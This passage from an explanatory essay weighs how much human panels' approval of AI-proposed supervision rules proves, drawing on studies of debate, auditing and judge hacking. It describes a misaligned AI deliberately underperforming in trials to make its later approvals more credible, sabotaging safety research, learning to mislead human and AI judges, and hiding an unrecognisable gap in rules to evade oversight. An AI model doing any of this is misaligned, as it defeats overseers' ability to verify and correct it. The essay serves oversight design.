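People's agreement with a newer model was even weaker evidence that it was right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two statements about an unfamiliar technology and was assigned the true and the false statement equally often. People were right 51% of the time before the exchange and 49% after it. Since Claude argued for the false statement half the time and people ended up right about half the time, they must have agreed with it about equally often whether its statement was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.

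The participants in these experiments were not specialists and had only minutes, while a panel of engineers might have days. But expertise may not be enough. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), auditors examined AI safety studies, about half of them deliberately flawed, and barely beat chance at identifying the flawed ones.

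### Improving the panel

Hearing from an opponent helped people more than hearing from a single adviser. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate between two copies of the model improved from 41% accuracy to 58%. Discussing the debate in a group afterward added nothing, but combining individual votes, weighted by each person's confidence, brought accuracy to 65%. If people are equally good at recognising true and false statements, 65% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and the head of security would reach a probability of 0.88.

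Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70% of the time after a debate, against 60% after hearing one adviser. On the same assumption, the ratio for debate would be 2.3, just enough to raise her probability to 0.90. But much of the accuracy after debate came from what people already knew, since they were right 63% of the time before it started. She could ask the engineers to vote separately and have a second AI argue against the proposed rules. But she would have to run the trials the same way, because an estimate of b from one procedure doesn't apply to another.

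She could also tell the trial panels, after each decision, whether the rules were flawed. Jones and colleagues tested this kind of feedback with questions that students had answered correctly and confidently. After four conversations in which the AI had always been wrong, it still talked 48% of students out of the right answer if they had received no feedback, compared with 21% if they had learned the correct answer after each conversation. The engineers who received feedback should then sit on the real panel, since otherwise the trials would measure the skill of people who are better trained than the real panel.

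### How the trials can mislead

No false approvals in 60 trials would be a far better result than any in the table. If b were 0.46, the chance of 60 refusals in a row would be about one in ten quadrillion, so luck cannot explain the difference. Either these engineers are much harder to fool than the people in the experiments, which is possible because they know the system, or the trials were easier than the real decision.

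The AI may have recognised the trials and failed them on purpose, as it could with other tests of ability. A misaligned AI would have a good reason to, because the worse it seems at getting flawed rules approved, the more its next approval will count in its favour. Shenoy and colleagues write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, but that some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

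An AI told to argue for flawed rules may do it badly even if it is trying to cooperate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that a model told to defend a wrong answer may not do it effectively, particularly if its training rewarded truthful answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when the position they defend matches their prior beliefs. A misaligned AI with its own reasons for wanting a gap in the rules might therefore argue for it better than the tested AI did when instructed to.

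The head of security can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the trials failed to show what the AI can do, and that b is 0.9 if they did fail. Her average b is then 0.22, and the posterior is 0.94. She can put the rules into force if she thinks the chance of failure is below about 41%. To reduce the doubt, she could have models from other developers argue for the same flawed sets. If a less capable model wins approval for several of them, the AI she tested probably held back.

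An estimate of b also goes out of date when the model changes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge accepted their answers. For one of these models, a judge that accepted 16% of wrong answers before training accepted 47% late in the run. With a weaker judge, the figure rose from 27% to 86%. The models did not become detectably better at solving new problems.

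Human judges can be misled too, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Students with programming experience judged their model's programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. A more capable model may mislead judges even without being trained against them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. The company therefore needs new trials whenever the developer replaces or retrains the model, and it should keep the panels' verdicts out of the training data.

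The hardest problem is that the trials can include only gaps that someone at the company knows how to recognise. For some kinds of plan, even specialists can't agree on which are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals written by an AI. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time (chance would give about 50%). Agreement reached 77% only after discussion, and only for pairs that had received confident and clearly different scores. Anthropic cites a related warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that an automated researcher's errors can go undetected in work people cannot supervise well.

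If supervision rules can contain a gap that none of the engineers would recognise, a misaligned AI that knew of one would choose it over any gap used in the trials. The panel would approve rules with that gap as readily as sound ones, so b would be 0.9 even though the panels refused all 60 flawed sets in the trials. The approval would then leave the head of security's probability at 0.80, where it started. If she thinks such a gap is likely, she should keep the reviews, or allow unreviewed changes only in parts of the system where a harmful change could do little damage.
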